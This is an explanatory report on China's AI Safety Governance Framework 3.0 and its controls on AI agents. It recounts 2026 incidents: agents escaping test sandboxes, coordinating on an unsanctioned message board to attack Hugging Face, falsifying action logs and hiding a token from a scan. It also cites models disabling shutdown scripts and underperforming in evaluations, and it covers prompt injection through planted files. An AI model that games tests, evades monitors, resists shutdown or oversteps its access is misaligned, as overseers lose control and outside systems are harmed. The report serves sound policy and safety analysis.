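# Controls on AI agents in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

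## The framework, its authors and its earlier versions

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that classifies AI risks and pairs them with countermeasures. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a Chinese standards body, has issued a version every September since 2024. The third, Framework 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026. It is the first version to treat AI agents as a separate risk class, and it adds an appendix on how to manage them.

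### Agents, safeguards and sandboxes

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, using tools, accounts and memory. A chatbot only answers, and the user decides what to do with the answer. Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, gives the example of a user who tells a phone agent to book a flight to Shanghai for at most 5,000 yuan. The agent has to read the calendar, confirm the user's identity details, compare prices, pick a flight, enter the booking system, submit the order, call a payment tool and add the trip to the calendar. It may later have to rebook or seek a refund. If the agent gets the price wrong, it may already have spent the money, whereas the user could ignore a wrong price from a chatbot.

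Each of these steps requires a permission, which is the right to read certain data, call certain tools or take certain actions. A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model or agent from doing something forbidden. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and build others around it, such as a check that runs before every payment. According to the Huxiu commentary, permissions, credentials and sandboxes are hard boundaries, while trained safeguards are soft constraints because a model can misread its goal or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input.

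A sandbox, in the technical sense, is an isolated computing environment in which an agent can act without reaching outside systems. Testers can let an agent delete files there because the files are copies. Chinese officials also use the word for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator tolerates some errors in a new product. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses both senses. The regulatory sense appears in the first principle and a section of the governance chapter, and the technical sense appears in a passage on cyberattacks by agents.

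### The authors and the release

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China but takes its political direction from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It says TC260 sits under the CAC and is responsible for many of China's technical AI standards.

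The committee had been working on agents for some months before September. Its new AI safety working group first met on 31 March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. On 4 April TC260 put agent safety on its list of priorities for the year. It also published a 90-page report on autonomous agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises the report, which lists eleven threats with mitigations for each and proposes eight new standards. The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, is a member of the working group. Most of the threats were near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but the drafters also included limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for human intervention.

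TC260 brought together research institutes, companies and specialist bodies to draft Framework 3.0 under CAC guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among them. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, had organised the drafting of version 2.0 a year earlier, according to the CAC notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, so some of the companies that the framework addresses also helped write it.

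TC260 presented the new version in Jinan, Shandong province, at the opening ceremony of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. The framework is guidance, not law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow.

An official English translation accompanies the Chinese text. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing was writing for Western audiences. The inference is weak because both earlier versions also had English translations. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main readers of version 2.0 were Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They cited the standards that had followed from version 1.0 and the choice to release version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations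 General Assembly. TC260 used the same annual event in 2026.

### How the document is built

The Chinese text runs to 48 pages. Its parts are as follows.

| Part | Subject | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | Five principles of governance | 2 |
| Chapter 2 | Risks, in three classes | 3 |
| Chapter 3 | Technical countermeasures | 14 |
| Chapter 4 | Governance measures, including regulatory sandboxes | 20 |
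| Chapter 5 | Safety guidelines for four groups of actors | 25 |
| Appendix 1 | Principles for grading risks | 34 |
| Appendix 2 | Risk management framework for agents | 37 |
| Appendix 3 | Fundamental principles for trustworthy AI | 46 |

The three risk classes differ by origin. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environment in which they run. Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI, or when a deployed system goes wrong. Derivative risks are effects on society, the natural environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 also includes the possibility of AI escaping human control. Agents come first among the application risks, ahead of embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body).

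Chapter 3 has the same three divisions as chapter 2, so each class of risk has its own section of technical countermeasures. Chapter 4 covers institutions. According to a summary by the state broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), government departments are to handle rules, standards and monitoring, while companies are to build safety requirements into every step from a product's design to its retirement. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, conceded in the same piece that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

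Chapter 5 has four sets of guidelines, one each for people who develop models and algorithms, people who build and deploy applications, operators, and people who use the applications. A company may fall under several sets at once, for instance if it trains a model, turns it into an agent and runs the agent as a service.

This report takes the wording of Framework 3.0 from the Chinese text of the preface, the principles and the risk clauses of chapter 2 up to the box on autonomous cyberattacks. For the later chapters and the appendices, it uses the headings, along with official summaries and commentary.

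### The appendix on agents

Appendix 2, titled "Agentic AI risk management framework" in English, takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the entire chapter of technical countermeasures. A Huxiu commentary reports that Framework 3.0 covers the risks of agents across eight stages of their life cycle: design, deployment, instruction input, planning, tool calls, memory, output and retirement. Huxiu attributes this list to the framework as a whole, but it probably comes from Appendix 2, because chapter 2 groups its agent entries into four kinds of risk (identity and permissions, planning, tool calls, and memory), none of which covers design or retirement.

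For the flight-booking agent, the maker would decide at the design stage whether it may pay for anything. At deployment, somebody would connect it to a calendar and a payment account. The user would then set the destination and budget, and the agent would plan the steps, call the booking and payment tools, keep the traveller's identity details in memory and report the result. At retirement, somebody would have to cancel its credentials and deal with the data it has stored, or the unused program would still have access to a bank account. Testing the model's answers would cover only a small part of these stages.

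In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese version of the same interview, Wen gave a broader reason for listing agents separately. Wen said that people in the earlier internet era carried their conduct from the physical world into cyberspace, whereas what agents do in a virtual environment now has effects outside it. In the framework's preface, TC260 similarly describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks", and mentions work assistants, personal assistants and phones with built-in agents as products that have brought this change to ordinary users.

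### Loss of control in three versions

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, interrupt or correct an AI system. The idea has been in the framework from the start, but its position and wording have changed.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), released on 9 September, had only two classes of risk, inherent and application. Loss of control came at the end of the second class, as the last of the ethical risks, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In a single sentence, TC260 describes AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to "seize control from humans". The official English text reads "there is a risk" of this; Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), used the more guarded wording that it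 could not be ruled out. Elsewhere in version 1.0, "loss of control" means the failure of a system, such as a self-driving car, after improper use or an attack. The risk chapter has no entry on agents.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) described the change as a move from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle. Geopolitechs compared the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The drafters added derivative risks as a third class and a scheme for grading risks. They also made the 2024 scenario more specific. In the new version, AI might first undergo a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. Such a leap would leave people less time to notice a problem.

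Version 2.0 also added a governance principle, which The Straits Times translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained it as a guard against dangers to human survival and development. The first item in a new appendix on trustworthy AI was human control, meaning that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control", in effect an emergency stop, for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer cite the law professor Hong Yanqing, who considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Sheehan and Singer were more cautious about its importance, because control of political content had until then driven most of China's binding AI rules.

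In 2026 the subject moved into the preface, where TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend", in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and improve themselves recursively, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control, and says the question calls for "attention and vigilance". It gives no data for the trend in the preface, so the claim is best read as an official judgement, but it still differs from the 2024 scenario, which lay entirely in the future.

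The principle on loss of control is now number 1.5, the last of the five. In it, TC260 calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks", such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The stated aim is that AI should always remain under human control, which is almost word for word what President Xi Jinping said in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as The Straits Times reports. If the expert commentary of 2025 is a fair guide, the principle was at first mainly about a remote catastrophe, but the first example in the 2026 version is agents, a kind of product that people already have on their phones.

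### The May 2026 Opinions

On 8 May 2026, four months before Framework 3.0, three Chinese agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (the May 2026 Opinions). According to AlgeriaTech, the agencies were the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planner) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. MLex described the document as China's first national policy framework for AI agents, with tiers of governance that depend on the setting and the potential risk. The agencies define an agent by five abilities: perception, memory, decision, interaction and execution. They aim to promote agents as well as control them. Geopolitechs read the text as typical Chinese industrial policy, in which the state acknowledges the risks but makes clear that it does not intend to miss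 the industrial opportunity.

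## The agent behaviour it warns of, and the incidents behind the warning

Chapter 2 of Framework 3.0 deals with dangerous agent behaviour in three places. Clause 2.1.1(d) covers models that act against their operators' expectations, clause 2.2.1 lists four risks of agents, and clause 2.2.3(c) covers agents that attack computer systems without being asked to. Two boxes add examples, which TC260 credits to industry reports, research and tests. Several of these examples closely resemble incidents that AI companies and testers disclosed in July and August 2026.

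### Models that break rules

In clause 2.1.1(d), TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The framework lists this as an inherent risk, alongside hallucination and attacks through planted instructions, so the behaviour counts as a defect of the model, not misuse by a customer.

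Box 1 gives three examples. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Some detected that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict. Others, trying to raise a test score, used weaknesses or configuration errors in a test environment to get out and enter real outside systems.

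The first example undermines the off switch. The second undermines testing, because a model that recognises a test can make the results worthless. The third undermines the sandbox. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its safety evaluation harder to trust.

### Four risks of agents

The clause on agents is much shorter than its prominence in the framework would suggest. It has four entries of a sentence each.

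- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker may steal an agent's credentials or impersonate it, or the agent may hold more rights than it needs. It can then call tools, take sensitive actions or open resources without authorisation.
- **Reasoning and planning.** An agent may misread what the user wants, stray from the right path or have its goal hijacked. TC260 names three sources of the trouble: limits in the agent's design, changes in its surroundings and malicious interference.
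- **Tool calls.** Attackers may hijack or poison the tools, interfaces and plug-ins that an agent uses, or contaminate the data that a tool returns. Tools may also become overloaded.
- **Memory.** An agent has a short-term memory for the current task and a long-term store. It may keep things it should not keep, or its memories may become distorted. An attacker may also contaminate or steal them. The results are wrong decisions or leaks of sensitive data.

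Most of these entries involve an attacker, and a security team would recognise nearly all of them as ordinary cybersecurity risks applied to agents. The list does not include deliberate rule-breaking by the agent itself. TC260 placed the behaviour in Box 1 under models, so a company that read only the entry headed "agents" would miss it.

The four entries in clause 2.2.1 also treat each software agent on its own, although cooperation between agents was central to the best-documented incident of the summer. TC260 does address groups in the next clause, on robots and other embodied AI, where it warns that one faulty unit, or behaviour that emerges only in a group, can turn a single failure into a failure of the whole system.

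### Attacks that nobody ordered

Clause 2.2.3 covers AI's effects on cybersecurity. Its first two entries concern attackers who can now give orders in plain language and defenders whose fixed rules and known samples no longer work. The third, 2.2.3(c), involves no human attacker. TC260 describes an agent that has a legitimate task, oversteps the rules while pursuing it, forms its own intention to attack and carries out the attack. In a severe case, this could cause a large security incident without warning.

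The clause does not depend on whether software can have an "intention", which is debatable. A bank whose systems an agent has entered suffers the same damage whatever went on inside the model. The lack of warning does matter in practice, because defenders usually look for a motive, a known group or a familiar method, and an agent that strays from an ordinary task provides none of these in advance.

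In Box 2, TC260 notes that agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and handle files. It warns that faulty reasoning can turn directly into a real operation if the model's constraints, the sandbox and live monitoring are all too weak. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

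### Three causes that call for different controls

Sorting the risks by why the agent went wrong is more useful for choosing a control than sorting them by where they arise, as TC260 does. The clauses then fall into three groups.

| Cause | Where it appears in chapter 2 | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks the agent | 2.2.1: stolen credentials, hijacked goals, poisoned tools, contaminated memory | Verified identities; checks on tools, inputs and stored data |
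| The agent misunderstands | 2.2.1: misread intentions, wrong paths, distorted memory | Human confirmation before irreversible actions; backups |
| The agent breaks a rule to reach its goal | 2.1.1(d), 2.2.3(c) and both boxes | Barriers the agent cannot alter; independent monitoring |

An agent told to book a flight to Shanghai for at most 5,000 yuan could go wrong in three ways. Hidden instructions on a web page might hijack it and make it send the traveller's identity number to a stranger. It might misunderstand the request and book the right flight on the wrong day. Or it might find no ticket within the limit and break the rule by splitting the payment in two, so that each half stays below 5,000 yuan. A clearer instruction would help with the wrong date but not with the split payment, because the agent already had the rule.

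There are real cases of each cause. *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (胡 and 秦, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper, describes the GitInject research published in June, which confirmed that malicious files in a software project could lead agents to leak credentials and could sway their code reviews. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in September that planted instructions could make an agent copy them into later emails, files and code comments. Such instructions could spread from one agent to the next.

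Misunderstanding is harder to document because outsiders seldom know how an agent interpreted its task. In April a coding agent running on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, deleted the software firm PocketOS's production database and its backups. The deletion caused confusion among the firm's customers before it recovered the data. 胡 and 秦 list the case as an unauthorised destructive act and give no cause. Human confirmation would have been a sensible control in either case. Li Zhongrui, a security researcher they interviewed, recommends it for deleting data and transferring money. Li also advises companies to assume that abnormal behaviour will occur and to limit the damage.

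Sometimes two causes overlap. 中国新闻周刊's *巨头慌了* (2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, describes an OpenAI test in which a model had to post its result on an internal messaging service, while the benchmark asked for publication on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark, spending about an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions before posting the result publicly. The conflicting instructions explain why it chose GitHub, but not why it treated the sandbox as an obstacle. The same model clearly broke the rules in another test, where it disguised an access token so that a security scan would miss it and stated in its reasoning that this was the purpose.

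OpenAI had noticed that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one kept trying. Persistence is valuable in an agent with a long task, and the model had just disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Persistence also makes rules less reliable, but developers cannot train it away without losing some of the product's usefulness.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

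The case closest to the framework's wording happened in July 2026. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed the attack to its model GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work.

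The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must exploit it to obtain a secret string, the "flag". The instructions ruled out every other route. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and meant each to work in isolation. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be beaten in the prescribed way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another.

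About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents near the end of their computing budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might inform the others. On 11 July the group began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

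Wijk and colleagues found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Early accounts had said the motive was to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out the flags. They believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had. They broke a rule, but they were also mistaken about the test, and correcting that mistake might have removed their motive.

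The agents had the rule, and in their written reasoning they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the other agents. At least a fifth of those studied expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries, in small trials. All the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw about this concerned fooling the automated scorer, not people. The phrase "deceiving evaluators" in TC260's clause 2.1.1(d) refers to evaluation staff, so on this evidence the incident matches it imperfectly, although an altered record would also have misled a human reader.

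Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. *一个月内七起“AI越狱”事件，性质已经悄悄变了* (2026), a survey of the summer's incidents by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,000 operations over four and a half days.

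OpenAI's agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 26 June agents gained full control of an internal software store. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy and restarted the experiments on 7 July, but the new message board appeared the next day.

OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered and could remove confidential details, though the investigators reported no important unmarked redactions. They could not question the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5 per cent, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The main numbers are more reliable than the anecdotes because they come from the message records, and the investigators traced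 sample messages back to the agents that wrote them.

### Was this the case that TC260 had in mind?

The third example in Box 1 matches the incident on almost every point. In both, a model seeking a test score broke through a barrier and reached a real outside system. Clause 2.2.3(c) also fits the incident. Chinese officials knew of the case, since China's Ministry of State Security, 国家安全部 (2026), published a warning about it on 5 August, almost six weeks before the framework came out. The ministry said the model had found its own target and entered Hugging Face without any human instruction, and that such behaviour in government, finance or energy could have unthinkable consequences.

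The ministry also used the incident to criticise closed models, whose inner workings are not public. It argued that users of such a "black box" may have no warning of an incident and no way to stop it or trace it afterwards. TC260 similarly writes in clause 2.1.1(b) that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. It is more even-handed than the ministry, because it adds in the same clause that users of open-source models can remove the safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy.

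Part of the ministry's argument had a factual basis. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. That advantage in investigating the attack does not show that an open model would have been less likely to carry one out.

### Kimi K3 and the open door

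Another incident, in August, involved Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American security firm Frontier Security was testing the model on exercises in defending computer systems. It used software developed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, and press accounts often wrongly describe the test as AISI's own. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model reached the open internet, found the benchmark's published answers and copied them, but did not hack anyone.

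A configuration error had left internet access open, and Frontier and AISI disagree about who was responsible. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier believed it was using the default settings, while AISI blamed the tester's own choices. The site that published this account presents its writers as "minds", which suggests the text is machine-written, so the details of AISI's reply should be read with some caution.

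Frontier's researchers called the behaviour "specification gaming", according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. The term describes a system that achieves the measured goal without doing what the evaluator intended, so the case belongs with rule-breaking for a goal. It is a weak example, however, because Frontier only expected the sandbox to block outside access, whereas the ExploitGym agents were under an explicit ban.

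Kimi K3 is more worrying in another respect. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, pointed out that the American models were unreleased or had lowered safeguards, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3, and nobody can recall the copies. However, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found its hacking ability well below that of the newest frontier models in a separate joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

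The Kimi K3 incident only partly matches Box 1, because the model used a configuration error but did not enter an outside system. It better fits the passage in Box 2 about models that connect to outside networks. Frontier published its findings on 6 August, early enough that TC260 could have included the incident.

### How much the tests reveal about the models

胡 and 秦 caution that not all of the summer's cases can be blamed on models breaking out, since some arose because evaluators had opened network access by mistake. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* traces several American cases to an error by one contractor, Irregular. Conditions differed considerably between tests.

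| Test | Network access | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Blocked, but agents got out | Filters against hacking off | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | Open by mistake | Lowered, or model unreleased | Models reached real companies' systems |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Open on purpose | Some filters off | 19 unsanctioned actions, no known harm |
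| Frontier Security, disclosed 6 August | Open by mistake | As in the public model | Kimi K3 copied the answers |

The Anthropic cases are evidence of what a model does once it is outside, but not of its ability to break out, because the network was open. 钛媒体 reports that in each of four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 noted that its target might be a real company and continued anyway. Twice it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It eventually reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

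Claude Mythos 5 came closer to stopping. It reasoned that publishing a piece of harmful software would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would be wrong. It then took odd details of its surroundings as proof that it was in a simulation and published the software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within an hour. The model had recognised the harm and settled its doubt in the way that let it finish the task, though a sceptic could call this an honest mistake because it was supposed to be in a simulation. An evaluator's mistake made the release possible, but the decision to publish reflected the model's own tendency.

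AISI's own incident provides the closest thing to a rate of unsanctioned action. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes the technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, or about one for every six attempts. This figure applies to models given hacking tasks and weakened filters, not to agents doing ordinary office work such as sorting invoices.

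In the OpenAI case, only some 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents took part, and most of those ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. But nearly all the agents that found the message board during the attack joined in, so the overall share may be low more because few agents found the board than because many would have refused. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them readier to accept assignments from strangers.

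Even a low failure rate can cause frequent incidents when many agents are running. Li Zhongrui asked readers of The Paper to imagine a company with a thousand agents, each doing a hundred tasks a day. If one task in 100,000 went wrong, the company would have an average of one incident a day. Li was more worried that agents can learn from one another, so their failures do not stay independent.

Chinese experts disagree about what to conclude. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told 中国新闻周刊 in July that people were overestimating the danger of losing control and that AI was still a tool, although Liu agreed that agents made the safety problem harder. The detailed findings on the message board, which appeared a month later, partly support Liu because the agents had no goal beyond a test score. But they also show that this trivial goal was enough to lead to a serious break-in.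 Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Parallels from after the framework's release

Some of the evidence that commentators connect with Framework 3.0 appeared after 14 September, so TC260 cannot have been alluding to it. On 21 September the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, which reviewed the Hugging Face incident. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电, gives the brief's title as a warning about the risk of losing human control. According to the report, the panel described agents that broke out of their isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, with no human instruction at any step.

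The brief reviews a known case, so it adds more authority than new evidence. Two of its points need qualifying in light of the METR and Redwood inquiry. The agents aimed their deception at an automated scorer, and many acted on assignments from other agents. The phrase "without human instruction" is accurate, but it omits these assignments between agents, which a control on single agents would miss.

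Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, gave 青州广电 an explanation that fits the third cause. Zeng said models learn from the internet how people solve problems, including by immoral means, and have not been taught well enough which means are unacceptable. In Zeng's view, the models intend no harm, but their methods are dangerous. Zeng also thought solid sandboxes and outside supervision would have prevented most of the cases.

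The same broadcast covered an incident that had not been public before that week. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics without authorisation and opened non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The case closely parallels clause 2.1.1(d) and shows that the public record was incomplete when TC260 drafted its examples.

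There is less evidence about Chinese agents. A Reuters review, published in The Star on 29 September as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found that agents running on Chinese models had learnt to deceive, get round restrictions and conceal failure. It drew on research documents and experts, so it is evidence of what these agents can do under study, not of damage they have caused. Still, it matches the deception and concealment in clause 2.1.1(d) more directly than Kimi K3 does. Thorbecke mentions a paper co-authored by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that calls agent behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. His doubt may have been justified for large break-ins, but Kimi K3 and the Reuters review suggest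 that Chinese AI is advanced enough to cheat and conceal.

*OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！* (陈, 2026) reports a later parallel to the simulated attacks in Box 2, an AISI result of 1 December. The institute had spent five months building a test network modelled on a well-defended company's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the public safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than planned. The models were also told to attack, so the result measures their ability, not whether they would attack unprompted. But an agent with this ability could do more damage if it did. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best by four to six months, so models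 that anyone can download would have similar skills during 2027.

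## Risk grades, identity and permissions

In several of the summer's incidents, an agent had access to far more than its task required, sometimes only because somebody had left a network connection open. Chinese rule-makers want companies to decide what an agent can access before it starts work. Framework 3.0 offers a way to grade the risk, and the May 2026 Opinions divide decisions between the user and the agent. Much of the technical detail comes from industry guides, commercial products and commentary, none of which is an official interpretation of the framework.

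### Grading the risk

In principle 1.2, TC260 says to grade risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and to match countermeasures to the grade. The scenario matters because the same model can do much more harm approving loans than drafting invitations. A more intelligent system can take more steps before anyone checks it. When a system is used at scale, rare errors happen regularly, as in Li Zhongrui's example of a thousand agents that cause an incident a day.

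The principle doesn't specify how many grades there are or which measures each one triggers. Appendix 1 has three pages on the principles of grading. CNR reports only that the new version puts more weight than its predecessors on grading and on measures that fit the grade. In the interview excerpted by China Daily, Wen Yuheng argued that the level of protection should follow the specific risks that emerge as a product develops, rather than a fixed balance between safety and innovation. A company that took this advice would have to regrade its agent after every major change.

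The three dimensions can suggest different grades for the same agent. The flight-booking agent works in an everyday setting, travel, which suggests a low grade. But it also handles identity documents and money, plans many steps by itself and may come installed on millions of phones, which all suggest a higher one.

The May 2026 Opinions contain a simpler scheme, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates into English in full. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. In lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on self-assessment and platform rules. A booking agent with access to a bank account does not clearly belong in either tier.

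Other Chinese schemes use numbered levels that look alike but measure different things. Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) describes a guide to the security of AI assistants, which the news agency's website published on 10 June with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and others. Its levels grade how well an assistant is protected, from L1, which covers basic compliance, to L5, at which an assistant should withstand long, sophisticated attacks. A day later, DoNews' *京东发布国内首个智能体自主支付协议* (2026) reported on a payment protocol from the retailer JD.com whose levels, L0 to L5, grade an agent's autonomy. An L4 rating therefore means that an agent is well protected under the guide, but only that it is highly autonomous under JD.com's protocol.

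Researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that one risk level for a whole system is enough. Their August article in *Nature*, summarised in 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), criticises the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST for this reason. The researchers propose profiling each agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. Simply dividing systems into agents and non-agents hides the difference between an agent that only moves pieces on a simulated board and one that calls payment services or controls machines.

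| Scheme | What it grades | Levels or dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0, principle 1.2 | Risk | Scenario, level of intelligence, scale of use |
| May 2026 Opinions | Risk | Sensitive sectors and key industries; lower-risk fields |
| Xinhua and CAICT guide | Strength of protection | L1 to L5 |
| JD.com protocol | Autonomy | L0 to L5 |
| Google DeepMind profile | Properties of the agent | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality |

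TC260's scheme includes setting and scale, which the DeepMind profile leaves out. However, its "level of intelligence" seems to combine autonomy and generality, which can vary independently. A self-driving taxi, for example, is highly autonomous but can do only one thing.

Any risk grade can also become outdated if the same product gains new abilities. A Huxiu commentary gives the example of an agent that starts the morning able only to read email. That afternoon it installs an add-on for sending email, the next day it gains access to a company database, and a week later it has a payment service. The commentary therefore recommends assessing each action as well as the product and the agent. Opening a weather page and paying a supplier five million yuan may each take one tool call, but only the payment is hard to undo.

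### Who may decide

In point 6 of the Opinions, the three agencies ask for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and has the final say over them. The agent may not go beyond what the user authorised.

The agencies do not list which decisions fall into which class. Geopolitechs points out that ordinary product features may now raise regulatory questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers, approve loans or control industrial equipment. Some answers are emerging sector by sector. Under trial rules in Shanghai, cited by Huxiu, an agent that helps supervise government procurement may not replace the legally authorised body in making a finding or a decision. The Xinhua and CAICT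 guide says that in medicine, an assistant's advice may not replace a licensed doctor. In financial services, it requires a person to review every operation involving funds.

Such rules limit an agent's authority but not necessarily its intelligence. Huxiu gives the example of a judicial agent that reads 100,000 documents, flags risks and recommends a decision, but has no authority to sign a legal document.

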